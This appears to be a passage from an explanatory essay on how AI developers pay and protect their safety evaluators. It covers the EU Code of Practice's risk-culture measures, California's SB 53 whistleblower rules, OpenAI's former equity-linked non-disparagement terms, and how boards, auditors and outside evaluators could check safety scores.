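The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies the same idea to AI developers. Measure 8.3 of its safety and security chapter, which covers developers of the most advanced models, lists signs of a healthy risk culture. One sign is that risk staff are "independent and incentivised to avoid under- or over-estimation of risk", in the wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

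Paying evaluators in shares gives them a reason to underestimate risk, while a bonus for each blocked launch would give them a reason to overestimate it. A fixed salary gives them neither reason. But the measure doesn't mention cash or shares, and it lists incentives alongside clear communication from leaders, open challenge of decisions and reporting channels that staff use. A company that pays its evaluators in shares could point to the other items in its defence.

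A related measure, 8.1, suggests that an executive who isn't directly involved in the risky business, such as a chief risk officer, should support and monitor the company's risk management. This resembles the separation of control staff in finance, but the measure doesn't include the rule on pay.

Signing the code is voluntary. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter describe the code as a tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs agrees, among other commitments, to give the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and a report on each model. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so.

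Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those requirements by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering a recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission seems much more likely to ask a developer how it pays its evaluators and why it believes their judgement is unbiased than to recall a model because its testers own shares. Signatories must keep records of important decisions about risk, so they should be able to answer.

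Most developers had documented little on this subject before enforcement began. In December 2025 a review of 12 companies' safety frameworks scored eight of them at 10% or lower for risk culture. The review judged documents, so a company with a good culture could have scored low because it hadn't described it. A high score could also be misleading, because a company could copy a section like the one on healthy risk culture in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) without changing anyone's pay.

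### Can staff report problems without losing money?

Companies can also use shares to silence people after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

After the terms became public in May 2024, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. But the threat may have worked even if OpenAI never carried it out, because someone with most of their wealth in the company's equity would think carefully before risking it. Such a threat would worry an evaluator much less if they had already been paid in cash.

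This history complicates the case for malus at AI developers, because a company that can cancel an employee's shares for hiding a dangerous test result could use the same power against critics. The terms should therefore list the kinds of misconduct that allow a cut and state that reporting a safety problem is never one of them. Someone outside management should decide each case.

California's Senate Bill 53 now bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection suits risk evaluators well, but an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger may have to rely on more general employment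 law. Under the EU's code, signs of a healthy culture also include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not punishing those who report risks to the authorities in good faith.

Companies also make their own promises. In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer and to protect them from retaliation. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises address the problem that OpenAI's agreements created, but a company can change its own policy more easily than it can change a law.

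Retaliation is hard to prove when it takes the form of a slightly smaller bonus. Suppose a manager gives an evaluator 80% of a $60,000 target bonus while colleagues get 100%, and cites "communication style" as the reason. The evaluator has lost $12,000 and can't prove it was retaliation. A fixed salary with no bonus removes this risk. If evaluators do receive a bonus, the board's pay committee could set it, and could review the pay of anyone who reported a serious problem in the previous two years.

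### Who could check the safety scores?

Nobody should verify the score that decides their own bonus. A board committee, internal auditors or an outside evaluator could check the product lead's safety score before the company pays a bonus for it. Measure 8.1 of the EU's code gives all three a part in overseeing how a company manages risk.

Unlike the others, a board committee has the authority to cut pay. But its members work part-time and see mostly what management gives them. Few directors could tell from a test log that the testers had stopped too early. Directors also have to get on with the executives they assess, which may help explain the generous scores Microsoft's board gave Satya Nadella.

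Internal auditors can see the full records, question staff and run checks throughout the year. The FCA's code requires all but the smallest investment firms to have an independent internal review of their pay practices at least once a year. At an AI developer, though, the auditors are probably shareholders, and their own manager may report to an executive whose bonus they are checking. Paying them in cash and having them report to the board would help. They may still lack the technical skill to do more than confirm that a test took place.

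Outside evaluators are more likely to have that skill and don't need to own shares, but the company decides what they see and whether to hire them again. The EU's code reduces this dependence because developers are expected to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models and to let them publish, normally within 30 business days. According to the overview of the code, developers may use the findings only to assess systemic risk. So a company that wanted to base bonuses on outside tests would probably need a separate contract, with a fixed fee and a term of several years so that an unwelcome result didn't end the work.

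Each can do the part that suits it. Internal auditors can confirm that the records are complete, outside evaluators can repeat some of the tests, and the committee can then set the score and publish its reasons. The number of repeated tests makes a big difference. Suppose the lead's team has finished 20 safety reviews and two of them are worthless. If the outside evaluators repeat five at random, they have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones:

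1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) = 45%.

With ten reviews, the chance is 76%. They can do better by always repeating the reviews of the most dangerous capabilities and choosing the rest at random. The team shouldn't know in advance which ones will be chosen.
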